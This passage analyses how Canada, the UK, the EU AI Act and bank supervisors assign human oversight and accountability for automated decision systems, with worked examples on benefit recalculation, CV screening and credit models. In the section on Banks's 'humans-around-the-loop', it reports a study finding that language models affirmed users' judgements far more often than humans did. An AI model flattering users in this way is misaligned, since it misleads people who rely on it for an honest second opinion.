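Departments have assessed many kinds of software and publish the results on the Open Government Portal. These include assessments of a mental health benefit for veterans and of the software that recognised proof of vaccination in ArriveCAN, an app for travellers. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2026) describes a search tool that helps pay advisers find the rules that apply to a case.

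One example is a system used for unemployment benefits. When new information arrives about a claim, officers may have to recalculate what the claimant should have received. This has produced about 300,000 pieces of work a year since 2013. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a model that predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the cases with no predicted change and give officers the rest. The system had a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which put it at Level I.

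Eighteen of the 30 risk points came from questions about data. The department gave only one point to each of five kinds of impact, including the impact on people's economic interests, because it expected little or no impact. It reported that the model correctly identified claims with no change 90% of the time. It also acknowledged the worst case, in which the model marks a claim as unchanged when the claimant is owed more, but the 90% figure doesn't measure how often this happens.

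Level I requires no human decision, but the department chose to have staff check a random sample of the claims that the model marked as unchanged. Officers also recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about it. This helps claimants who suspect a mistake, but those who don't know that a model closed their case have little reason to ask, and at Level I the department did not have to send a notice.

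The same department chose a different safeguard for software that processes applications for Social Insurance Numbers, which people need to work in Canada. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2025) states that the software will never reject an application and that an agent will review any potential rejection. A person therefore reviews the cases where a mistake would hurt the applicant most, but doesn't have to check every approval. This safeguard would also suit the disability benefit, whatever its level, although officers would need another way to find people the software had wrongly approved.

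### Departments score themselves

The department that wants to use a system answers the questions about it, so the people who gain from a low score also produce it. They are probably more often optimistic or careless than dishonest. In the unemployment benefit assessment, the department gave the same two sentences about reducing the backlog as its answer to six different questions. Two of these were about why the system would have little or no impact on rights and on equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy. The department also said that the system would interface with other IT systems, but later claimed a mitigation point for using the information in a closed system with no connections to any other. It may have had some distinction in mind, but it did not explain one.

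The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the option with the lowest score when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it means that a department that knows less about its system may get a lower impact level. The revised questionnaire does include "unsure" as an answer to some questions, such as whether the training data contains biases, and a department that chooses it must explain why.

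Peer review is a partial check. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, it is mandatory at Levels II, III and IV. The 2024 draft also had the experts review the assessment as well as the system. But if a department wrongly scores a system at Level I, no expert has to look at it, so peer review is missing where too low a score has the greatest effect.

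Publishing these assessments lets outsiders look for mistakes, though they may not see everything they need. Canada's immigration department, IRCC (2023), assessed one of its systems as Level II, based on a raw impact score of 52 and a mitigation score of 35. It warned that it might not disclose the system's rules to the public, to protect the integrity of the immigration system. There may be good reason to withhold the rules, since applicants could use them to cheat, but without them outsiders can't check whether the department's answers are right.

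The government has heard similar concerns. In 2022 it consulted more than thirty groups about the directive. They asked the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat for better assessments that were easier to find, stronger oversight, a public register of systems and a study of whether the existing requirements worked. During the next review, AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) called for continuous monitoring, more human oversight and mandatory safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

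Some of these requests led to changes. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that amendments in 2023 added measures on bias testing and peer review, and that amendments in June 2025 strengthened senior officials' accountability and improved testing and monitoring. By November 2025 the government had also published an early version of the register, which it compiled from the assessments and other records, such as answers to questions in parliament.

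The questionnaire has grown from 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions to 65 and 41. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) also added a question about training staff to recognise automation bias, and a field for the name of the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme. The unemployment benefit assessment had named only the person who filled it in, a senior economic analyst. Departments must now approve their assessments as well as complete them, which makes it harder for a senior official to blame a poor one on an analyst. But the department still supplies the answers, and a senior official who wants to use the system may not question a convenient score.

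### The British alternative: start with a person

The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) is guidance for teams that build, buy or run AI in the public sector. It recommends a risk management team drawn from several professions, ideally led by an identifiable AI governance officer. This officer is responsible for overseeing how the organisation uses AI. Senior leaders decide how much risk the organisation will accept. Data teams manage the data and the process for developing and deploying the system, and other members cover law, security and user needs.

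British teams score each risk separately. They rate its likelihood and its impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. For the disability benefit, a team might give the wrongful refusal of eligible people a likelihood of 3 (a probability of 20% to 50%) and an impact of 4, for a score of 12 out of 25. The team then compares the risk with the organisation's appetite for risk and decides whether to avoid it, limit it, transfer it to someone else or accept it.

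No score obliges a British team to put a person in charge of the final decision. One team could have an officer review every refusal, while another with the same score could decide that an appeals process is enough. This flexibility lets a team put people where they would help most, whereas a Canadian department at Level III needs a human decision even on an obvious approval. But a British team under pressure to save money can also more easily decide that it needs no reviewer.

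The British guidance is more detailed about whether the people in charge can do their jobs. Teams should ask whether someone is ultimately accountable for the system and its outputs, and whether those managing the risks have enough authority, staff and money. If a human in the loop is supposed to help the system perform well, they should also ask whether that person has the necessary expertise and information. A Canadian department could satisfy the 2023 rule on final decisions with an officer who had completed the training but had only a minute for each case.

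Transferring a risk needs care. The UK Government describes this option as shifting some or all of the liability and responsibility to the third party best placed to manage the risk. A supplier might agree to pay for the harm its software causes, but an applicant wrongly refused a benefit will still expect the department to explain and correct the decision.

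## The EU AI Act: oversight as a legal requirement

For AI systems it classes as high-risk, the EU AI Act largely settles in advance who must manage a risk, whereas a British department can negotiate this with its supplier. The provider, which develops the system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, must make oversight possible. The deployer, which uses the system, must find people to carry out that oversight. Either can be fined for failing to meet its obligation.

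A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, is high-risk if it affects safety and the product needs an independent assessment under other EU laws. Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate duties and a voluntary code of practice.

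The Act entered into force in August 2024, but most of the duties described here will not apply until December 2027. A provider whose system has a listed use can also avoid them by documenting why the system poses no significant risk. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, the provider must still register the system in an EU database, and regulators can ask to see the provider's reasoning. Because providers assess their own systems, they have some of the same temptation to underrate the risk as Canadian departments do.

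### What the provider must do

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the AI system's life. The European Commission's official copy, *Article 9*, lists the steps. The provider identifies risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimates how serious they would be in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. It revises these estimates as data comes in after the sale. It must first reduce risks through the system's design, as far as technically feasible, and then add controls for those it can't eliminate. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

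The residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall, but Article 9 doesn't specify who makes this judgement. Article 17 partly fills the gap by requiring providers to keep an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff for every part of quality management, including the risk management system. A provider could use the framework to name a risk owner for each product. It could probably also comply by giving the job to a committee, as an organisation can under NIST's Govern 2.3. Providers that are financial institutions can meet the Article 17 requirement by following the governance rules that already apply to them.

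Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so the Act doesn't require a person to approve every output.

AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, goes further in its non-binding guide to Article 14. It recommends a human in the loop for most high-risk uses and is wary of having a human on the loop because some harm to people's rights is hard to reverse. In one example, a doctor must validate each dose that a smart insulin pump proposes. But waiting for a doctor could be more dangerous than letting the pump act. The Act's flexible wording seems better suited to such cases than a general preference for prior approval.

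### What the deployer must do

The deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*, and give them the support they need. The deployer can otherwise organise its staff as it likes. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the system and tell the provider and the regulator. This duty calls for what Gaube and colleagues term systemic oversight, because a deployer could not meet it by only correcting individual outputs.

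Article 26 makes the deployer accountable as an organisation, but it doesn't require it to name a senior person responsible for the system. The accountability framework in Article 17 applies only to providers. In this respect, the Act requires less of a company that uses a high-risk system than Canada's directive requires of a government department, where an assistant deputy minister is responsible by default.

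*Article 27* of the Act also requires some deployers to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. This applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare and housing as examples of public services. The deployer must describe who could be affected, what harm they might suffer, how human oversight will work, and what it will do if the harm occurs, including its internal governance and complaints procedure. It must then notify the regulator of the results, which lets the regulator compare the plan with what happens later.

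Since the 2026 amendments, a deployer can reuse relevant parts of its existing assessment under data protection law. This saves work, but an organisation that copies its old answers about personal data may give little thought to oversight.

### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

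(a) They must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected performance. AESIA advises providers to explain the system in language that suits each group of users. In its example of software that helps award social benefits, officials would see how accurate the predictions were and whether similar families received similar treatment. Technicians would see the same information in technical terms.

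(b) They must be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is an odd requirement to place on a provider, which can't control what another company's employees keep in mind. AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to let the deployer check whether its staff notice. For example, the benefits software might propose an amount that doesn't fit a family's income. AESIA would allow this only in a test environment, because a deliberate error in live use could cause a real one. However, people who know they are being tested may pay more attention than usual. Awareness is also a modest aim, since a person can know about automation bias and still be subject to it.

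(c) Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 70 might mean a 70% probability or a rank above 70% of other cases, and an overseer who confuses these will make bad decisions even if the score is right. AESIA recommends counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to change for the system to reach a different result.

(d) They must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The provider can build in an override control, but only the deployer can make sure that employees aren't punished for using it. AESIA also wants the system to record its proposal and the person's final decision. A deployer could use these records to see how often its staff disagree with the system, though a low rate might mean that the system is good or that nobody is checking its output.

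(e) They must be able to intervene in the system's operation or stop it with a "stop" button or something similar that halts it in a safe state. The safe state depends on the system. A machine tool can stop moving, but an insulin pump that stops may leave the patient without insulin. AESIA therefore suggests planning how to continue the work after a shutdown.

### Two people for remote biometric identification

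Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, usually by comparing their faces with a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer can't act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose a stadium uses such a system to look for banned fans, and each of two guards would wrongly confirm 10% of its false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1% of the false matches. If they look at the same blurred image beside the same high confidence score, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and in the worst case the second guard catches none of the first guard's mistakes. A stadium that takes the word "separately" seriously therefore wouldn't show the second guard what the first had decided.

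The two-person rule doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though a false match in these areas can lead to arrest or deportation. Article 26 sets other limits on police who search recorded footage. They need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority within 48 hours, except when they are first identifying a potential suspect from objective facts. They also can't take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output, but this still requires only one person to look at the match.

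### A worked example: screening job applicants

Suppose a parcel company receives 1,200 applications for 30 jobs as depot supervisors. It has bought a tool that scores each CV from 0 to 100 and recommends rejecting anyone below 50. 900 applicants score below 50. One of them ran a large depot for six years and then spent three years caring for her children. The vendor trained the tool on past hiring decisions, in which people with career gaps rarely got the job, and it scores her CV 41.

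Recruitment is on the Act's list, so the tool is high-risk once the rules apply. The vendor is the provider and the parcel company is the deployer. The Act doesn't specify individual features, but the two companies could comply as follows.

| Task | What the vendor builds or supplies | What the parcel company does |
|---|---|---|
| Find unfair patterns | Tests of whether career gaps lower scores; a correction or a warning | Follows the warning; reports new patterns to the vendor |
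| Interpret a score | An explanation of what raised or lowered it | Trains recruiters to read it |
| Resist automation bias | A test mode with deliberate errors | Tests recruiters before launch |
| Override a rejection | A way to move an applicant to the shortlist | Gives recruiters the authority and time to use it |
| Stop the tool | A halt that leaves waiting applications undecided | Decides who can stop it; has staff sort by hand |
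| Keep records | Logs of scores and recruiters' decisions | Keeps the logs; tells applicants about the tool |

The override is useful only if a recruiter sees the rejected applications. If she reads only the 300 on the shortlist, she can remove weak candidates but will never find the depot manager. If she has a 40-hour week to check the 900 rejections, she can spend two minutes and forty seconds on each, which may be enough to notice six years of relevant experience. She won't have enough time if her manager also expects her to arrange the interviews that week. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, argues that the Act requires someone who can override the system, while workplaces penalise that person. She gives no figures on how often this happens, but a target for applications processed per hour would have that effect.

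Who is responsible for the wrongful rejection depends on why it happened. If the vendor never tested for the effect of career gaps, it probably breached its duties under Article 9. If the vendor warned its customers about career gaps and the parcel company ignored the warning, or assigned oversight to an untrained temp, the parcel company is at fault under Article 26. Both companies could be at fault if the vendor's warning was vague and nobody at the parcel company asked what it meant. The full text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets fines for breaching either set of duties at up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower figure.

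The recruiter may also have had plenty of time, seen the applicant's experience and rejected the application anyway. The Act places no duty on the recruiter, so the parcel company must still answer for the decision, though it could discipline her under its own rules. AESIA is harsher in its comments on automation bias, treating final responsibility as inherent to the people who interact with the system. That makes sense for someone who had a real choice. But *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and argues that the law should avoid making scapegoats of the people involved. A recruiter blamed for rejecting applications she never saw would be one of Elish's moral crumple zones.

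The applicant has several ways to make the companies explain themselves. The parcel company must tell her that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about applicants. Under Article 86, she can ask it to explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. She can also complain to the regulator, and since the 2026 amendments a national equality body can obtain the companies' documents through the regulator if it needs them for its work. The applicant, the regulator and the equality body could each be part of what Bovens calls a forum. But the Act doesn't award her compensation or the job, so she would have to claim under other laws, such as those on sex discrimination. If she waits more than six months, the company may have deleted the logs.

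The vendor checks the tool's compliance itself before selling it, because among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can need an independent assessment. A regulator may therefore learn how the tool treats career gaps only after the tool has rejected many people.

The parcel company could have both sets of duties if it bypassed the vendor and used a general-purpose chatbot to rank the CVs. Under Article 25, a company that changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. The chatbot's developer would normally have to give the company technical documentation and describe known limitations. The amended article removes this duty if the developer has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The parcel company would then have to run a risk management system for the chatbot without a right to see its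 inner workings.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The vendor and the parcel company now have more time to prepare because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopted the Digital Omnibus as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a notice from the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the publication date as 24 July 2026. The regulation entered into force three days later. Lawmakers said the extra time was needed because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

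| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original AI literacy duty |
| 27 July 2026 | The weaker AI literacy duty |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (previously 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

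Older systems in the private sector may remain exempt for much longer. If a vendor first sells its screening tool before 2 December 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design, neither the vendor nor its customers have to meet the high-risk duties for that tool, even for copies sold after that date. The parcel company could in principle still be using the tool in 2035 without ever assigning anyone to oversee it under the Act. Most software changes often enough to make this unlikely, but the rule gives vendors a reason to describe their updates as minor.

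The rules allow some extra flexibility for regulated products. The European Commission can limit particular duties of providers, including the design duties in Article 14, where other EU product law gives at least equal protection. Lawmakers also moved most of the rules for machinery into the EU's machinery law, which must reflect the Act's requirements by August 2028.

The Omnibus left Articles 9, 14 and 26 unchanged, but it weakened a more general duty in Article 4. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to take measures to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. They now have to take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, without having to guarantee a particular level for any individual. Lawmakers said the earlier duty didn't suit every organisation and particularly burdened small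 ones.

Once Article 26 applies, the change should matter little for the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system, because they must have the necessary competence and training anyway. It matters more for colleagues with no oversight role, such as a depot manager who reads the scores before an interview, because only the weaker duty covers them. Until December 2027, only the weaker duty covers the recruiter too.

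### Draft standards for human oversight

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 specifies how many errors an overseer must catch. But Article 9 requires the provider to test its system against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand, and a careful provider could include a threshold for the share of planted errors that trained recruiters notice. Another provider might test only the accuracy of the scores and whether the override button works. Standards could narrow this difference by describing an adequate test.

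StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the European draft, prEN 18229-3, as providing terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for human oversight in any sector, mainly for organisations that supply AI systems. In December 2025, AESIA still listed human oversight, logging and transparency as the three subjects of another part of the same series, so human oversight has since received its own document. DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its record, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). A related draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment in May.

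If the Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. A regulator would find it harder to argue that a provider's design was inadequate, so the quality of the standard's test matters a great deal. Because the draft standard is mainly for providers, it may do little to show whether a particular employer's recruiters have enough time for oversight.

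To develop AI standards faster, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC can skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier consultation has a positive result (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They would then deal with any comments in the next version. If they skip the vote on prEN 18229-3, they could publish it without fixing a weakness that a trade union or hospital had pointed out. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary.

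The international draft, ISO/IEC DIS 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), applies to every type of organisation and to the whole life of an AI system, so the parcel company could use it as well as the vendor. A twelve-week ballot on the draft opened on 24 November 2025. The draft contains guidance rather than requirements, which makes it less useful to a regulator who wants to show that a company's oversight is inadequate.

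### Whether the Act relies on one person facing one machine

Even a well-designed test might measure the wrong thing if it studies one recruiter working alone with an AI system. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) objects that Article 14, like much of the research on oversight, treats oversight mainly as a relationship between an AI system and its designated human. Banks accepts that design can help but argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships between people.

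Banks starts from work by the organisational researchers Pakarinen and Huising, who found that experts in fields such as radiology, policing and law produce their expertise through dealings with other people. The usual view is that professionals carry their knowledge with them and apply it to whatever the machine produces. If Pakarinen and Huising are right, an overseer's ability to catch errors also depends on dealings with other people, and an employer can't secure it just by hiring someone competent and sending them on a course.

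Banks describes three sets of relationships. The first is among the professionals who use AI. A recruiter unsure about a career gap might once have asked a colleague, but a score of 41 looks so precise that asking seems unnecessary. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than humans did, and users preferred and trusted the models that affirmed them. That evidence applies more to a recruiter who asks a chatbot for a second opinion than to one who reads a score.

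The other relationships are between professionals and developers, and between professionals and the people their decisions affect. Recruiters could help the vendor choose and correct its training data, since they know why a good supervisor might have an unusual CV. An applicant can explain a gap that neither the recruiter nor the tool understands. In the example, calling the applicant would probably have helped more than a better explanation of her score.

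The Act's text answers this objection fairly well. It refers to "natural persons" in the plural and requires two of them for remote biometric identification. Under Article 9, the provider must consider the training that deployers are likely to have and the context in which they will use the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must support its overseers, can organise them in teams and must report certain risks to the provider. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system on them. Articles 27 and 86 connect the organisation with the people affected through complaint procedures and explanations. A company could therefore adopt all of Banks's ideas and comply with the law, which in some respects already encourages it to do so.

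But most of these provisions only require one party to inform another. The vendor sends instructions, the employer sends reports and the applicant receives an explanation, but none of them has to discuss a difficult case with anyone else. A law can also refer to "persons" without requiring more than one. Banks offers a theory and doesn't measure whether teams that talk more catch more errors, so it would be premature to turn her account into a detailed legal duty.

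The closest the Act comes to such a duty is Article 26, which requires deployers to give "necessary support". The parcel company could train one recruiter, give her written authority to override the tool and leave her to work through 900 rejections alone. It is arguable whether she would have the necessary support. Under the amended Act, the Commission is to issue guidelines on Article 26, and these could make clear that support includes time and a colleague to ask.

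## Banks: independent challenge and personally responsible managers

Large banks employ people to question their colleagues' models, which is more support than the EU AI Act clearly guarantees to a recruiter working alone. US bank supervisors encourage this through guidance. UK supervisors do the same and can also hold a named senior manager personally responsible when her part of the bank breaks the rules. Neither country relies on a person checking every model decision.

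### Model risk and effective challenge

The Federal Reserve published *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) on 17 April 2026, having written it with two other federal bank supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. Model risk is the potential for a model to have adverse financial consequences, often through bad decisions based on its output. Even an accurate model can carry a high risk if people misuse it, for example by applying a model of car loans to mortgages.

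The supervisors expect banks to examine riskier and more material models more closely. A model is more material if a large part of the business depends on it, or if it helps the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks. Complexity, doubtful assumptions and poor data add to the risk. For an immaterial model, a bank may do little more than list it and watch for changes. The bank should also consider its models together, since several of them may rely on the same faulty data.

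Sound management of these risks involves effective challenge, in which objective experts analyse a model critically and get it changed where necessary. They need the expertise to understand the model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to get changes made. A junior statistician may find a serious flaw but be unable to delay a launch. The chief executive could delay it but might not understand the statistics, while the model's author understands them but has a stake in the result.

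These challengers examine the model and its results over many cases, so their work is closer to what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight than to that of a human in the loop. Their role doesn't settle who is accountable, because a challenger can force a bank to fix a model without being accountable for losses on the bank's loans.

### One credit model, from development to audit

Suppose a bank with $80 billion in assets wants a model to decide personal loan applications. The model will estimate each applicant's probability of default, and the bank will automatically approve anyone below a set limit. It plans to lend $400 million this way in the first year. SR 26-2 advises banks to define who is responsible for each stage, but it doesn't specify who should have a veto. The bank could assign these responsibilities as follows.

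| Step | Who does the work | What they examine | Who can block the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Modelling team, with advice from lending staff | Purpose, data, assumptions and test results | Head of modelling |
| Validation | Experts who did not build the model | Whether the assumptions hold; predictions against actual defaults | Head of validation |
| Approval | Head of consumer lending, as risk owner, and chief risk officer | The validators' report; limits on use; residual risk | Either of them |
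| Monitoring | Lending analysts, who report to the risk owner and the validators | Missed payments; changes in who applies | Risk owner or head of validation, by suspending it |
| Audit | Internal auditors | Whether everyone else did their work properly | The board, if the auditors report a serious failure |

The modelling team first writes down what the model is for, then tests it on loans not used to build it, including loans from a later period. Lending managers can ask about results that surprise them, and their questions may expose an assumption the modellers took for granted.

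The validators examine the model's design and compare its predictions with actual defaults. Suppose they notice that most loans in the training data came from branches, but most new customers will apply online. The model predicted that 3% of past online borrowers would default, but 6% did. If new borrowers default at the same rate as past online borrowers and the bank loses 60% of the money on each defaulted loan, it will lose $14.4 million on the first year's lending instead of the expected $7.2 million.

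The head of consumer lending may still want to launch before a competitor does. The head of validation can stop her only if the bank has given him that power, and he is more likely to use it if his bonus doesn't depend on the launch. He could insist on a new model or allow the existing one only for branch customers. SR 26-2 accepts that an urgent business need may justify using a model before validation is complete, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. The bank would need to be strict about what counts as urgent, since a sales team can call almost any launch urgent.

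Once the model is in use, its errors may take a long time to appear. Many borrowers who default do so a year or more after getting the loan, so the analysts also watch for earlier signs, such as missed payments. They never find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The model could therefore turn away good applicants for years while its default figures looked excellent, and the bank would need separate checks for unfair treatment to discover this.

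Internal auditors assess whether the bank's model risk practices are rigorous and effective, as they would under the three lines model. They generally don't repeat the validation. One useful test would be to check how often the validators objected to a model and what happened next.

If the bank buys the model, the vendor may refuse to share its code or training data, but the supervisors still expect the bank to understand the design and monitor the results. In this example, the validators could have found the problem with online borrowers using only the model's predictions and the bank's own records.

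### What the supervisors removed in 2026

SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, which had shaped how American banks managed models since 2011. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) compares the two guidance documents in detail.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it is most relevant to | Those with at least $1 billion in assets | Those with more than $30 billion |
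| What effective challenge depends on | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence, and standing and influence |
| Independence of validators | Detailed treatment of reporting lines, pay and authority to challenge developers | Rigour of the review matters more than organisational structure |
| Board and senior managers | Detailed duties, with an annual review of policies | General principles, such as clear roles and accountability |
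| Internal audit | A list of tasks | Judge whether practices are rigorous and effective |

The supervisors also state that non-compliance with SR 26-2 "will not result in supervisory criticism", but in a footnote they keep the power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor model risk management. If the bank in the example dissolved its validation team, a supervisor would have to show that its lending had become unsafe or that it had broken a law before criticising it.

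SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions with limited human direction) because the supervisors consider them new and fast-changing. It still covers other kinds of AI, so it would apply to the credit model even if that model used machine learning, but not to a generative AI chatbot that negotiated repayment plans with the same borrowers. The bank would have to choose suitable controls for the chatbot under its general risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

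Supporters of the lighter text argue that banks had turned SR 11-7 into a checklist. According to Orrick, industry feedback and comments from the OCC indicated that banks, especially community banks, were applying it more rigidly than the supervisors had intended. The OCC had already clarified in 2025 that community banks didn't have to validate their models every year. A small bank with a simple, stable model gains little from annual validation, and its few experts could spend the time on greater risks.

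One could also reasonably argue that reporting lines should matter less. A validator in a separate department may be independent but know little about lending, whereas an analyst who works with loan officers might notice the difference between branch and online customers sooner. Thompson described the same conflict between independence and inside information.

The main argument against the change is that structure is easier to check than rigour. A supervisor can find out in an afternoon whether the head of validation reports to the head of lending. Judging whether his reviews are rigorous takes expertise and time, and the clearest evidence may be losses the bank has already suffered. SR 26-2 warns about conflicts of interest between developers and validators, so the supervisors have kept the principle of independence. But they have removed much of the detail that a validator could have cited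 when a more powerful colleague pressed him to hurry.

SR 26-2 also omits SR 11-7's detailed discussion of how to analyse overrides. If loan officers approve applicants whom the model would have refused, the bank can later compare how many of those applicants defaulted with how many the model predicted would default. This shows whether the officers' judgement improved the decisions, which few methods of human oversight measure.

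SR 26-2 is mostly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, which can afford separate validators and whose mistakes can do the most damage. The case for a lighter text is strongest for small banks, and the supervisors could have exempted them while keeping the detailed advice on independence for large ones. The OCC's bulletin cites supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in technology as reasons for the change, but gives no figures on how well the old guidance prevented failures, so it is hard to know what the banks have lost.

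### Britain's model risk principles and senior managers

British supervisors' guidance on models covers newer kinds of AI. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, issued its model risk principles for banks, SS1/23, in 2023. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, describes them as technology-agnostic in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) and says they deliberately include factors relevant to AI. In October 2025, the PRA met chief risk officers to discuss how the principles apply to AI and machine learning, including independent validation, explainability and monitoring.

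The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record experts from finance, technology and academia discussing whether the principles cover a generative system's components, such as its prompts, as well as the underlying model. A bank that validates the model but lets staff rewrite the prompts freely could end up using a system that nobody has tested.

Britain also has the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which holds individual managers responsible for parts of a financial firm. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to ensure that the business she is responsible for is under effective control. The PRA or the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, can take action against her if the firm breaks the rules in her area and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.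 This is accountability in Bovens's strict sense, with the regulator as the forum.

No senior manager has a dedicated regulatory responsibility for AI, and the regulators told Parliament that they saw no need to create one. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall on the chief operations officer, who is normally responsible for technology, and the chief risk officer, who manages risk controls. But the firm argues that managers who use AI in their own areas are unlikely to escape responsibility by pointing to those two officers. If a British bank used the credit model, its head of consumer lending would have to explain what she had done to make sure it treated applicants properly.

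The regime does not make her responsible for every bad outcome. In assessing a breach of its conduct rules, the FCA considers whether she was personally culpable, including whether she acted deliberately and whether her conduct fell below a reasonable standard. Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of a manager who approves an AI tool after a successful pilot, knowing that it may behave unexpectedly. The tool cuts the average time to reach an outcome from a month to two days. In 95% of cases, customers get the same result as before, but in the other 5% the tool fails and causes serious harm.

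Addleshaw Goddard thinks there are strong arguments that this manager is not personally culpable for approving the tool, but considers this arguable. Her conduct after the approval seems at least as important. A reasonable manager could approve the tool on the evidence from the pilot, but would find it much harder to defend keeping it in use after learning that one customer in twenty was suffering serious harm, or failing to set up any way to detect that harm.

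### Parliament's request for guidance

The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023), which summarises responses to a consultation, reports that respondents thought existing governance structures and the senior managers regime were sufficient to address AI risks. By January 2026, however, the House of Commons Treasury Committee had concluded that firms had "little practical clarity" about how existing rules applied to AI, according to the law firm HFW. The committee had heard that some senior managers struggled to assess the risks of complex, opaque tools.

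The committee asked the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what level of assurance senior managers need to avoid blame for harm that AI causes. The committee can't compel the FCA to act. Another law firm, HCR Law, hoped the guidance would settle whether a manager needs to understand only the general idea of a tool or its more complex features too. Firms disagreed on how much guidance they wanted. Some members of the industry body TheCityUK favoured non-binding worked examples, while others wanted clarification only for well-evidenced problems.

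In July, the Mills Review, which the FCA had launched to study the long-term effects of AI on retail finance, recommended building on the existing framework. According to Freshfields (2026), the review predicted that the senior managers regime would come under increasing pressure as AI moved from assisting people to acting for them. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expected the regime to remain unchanged, with some clarification of how it applied to autonomous AI.

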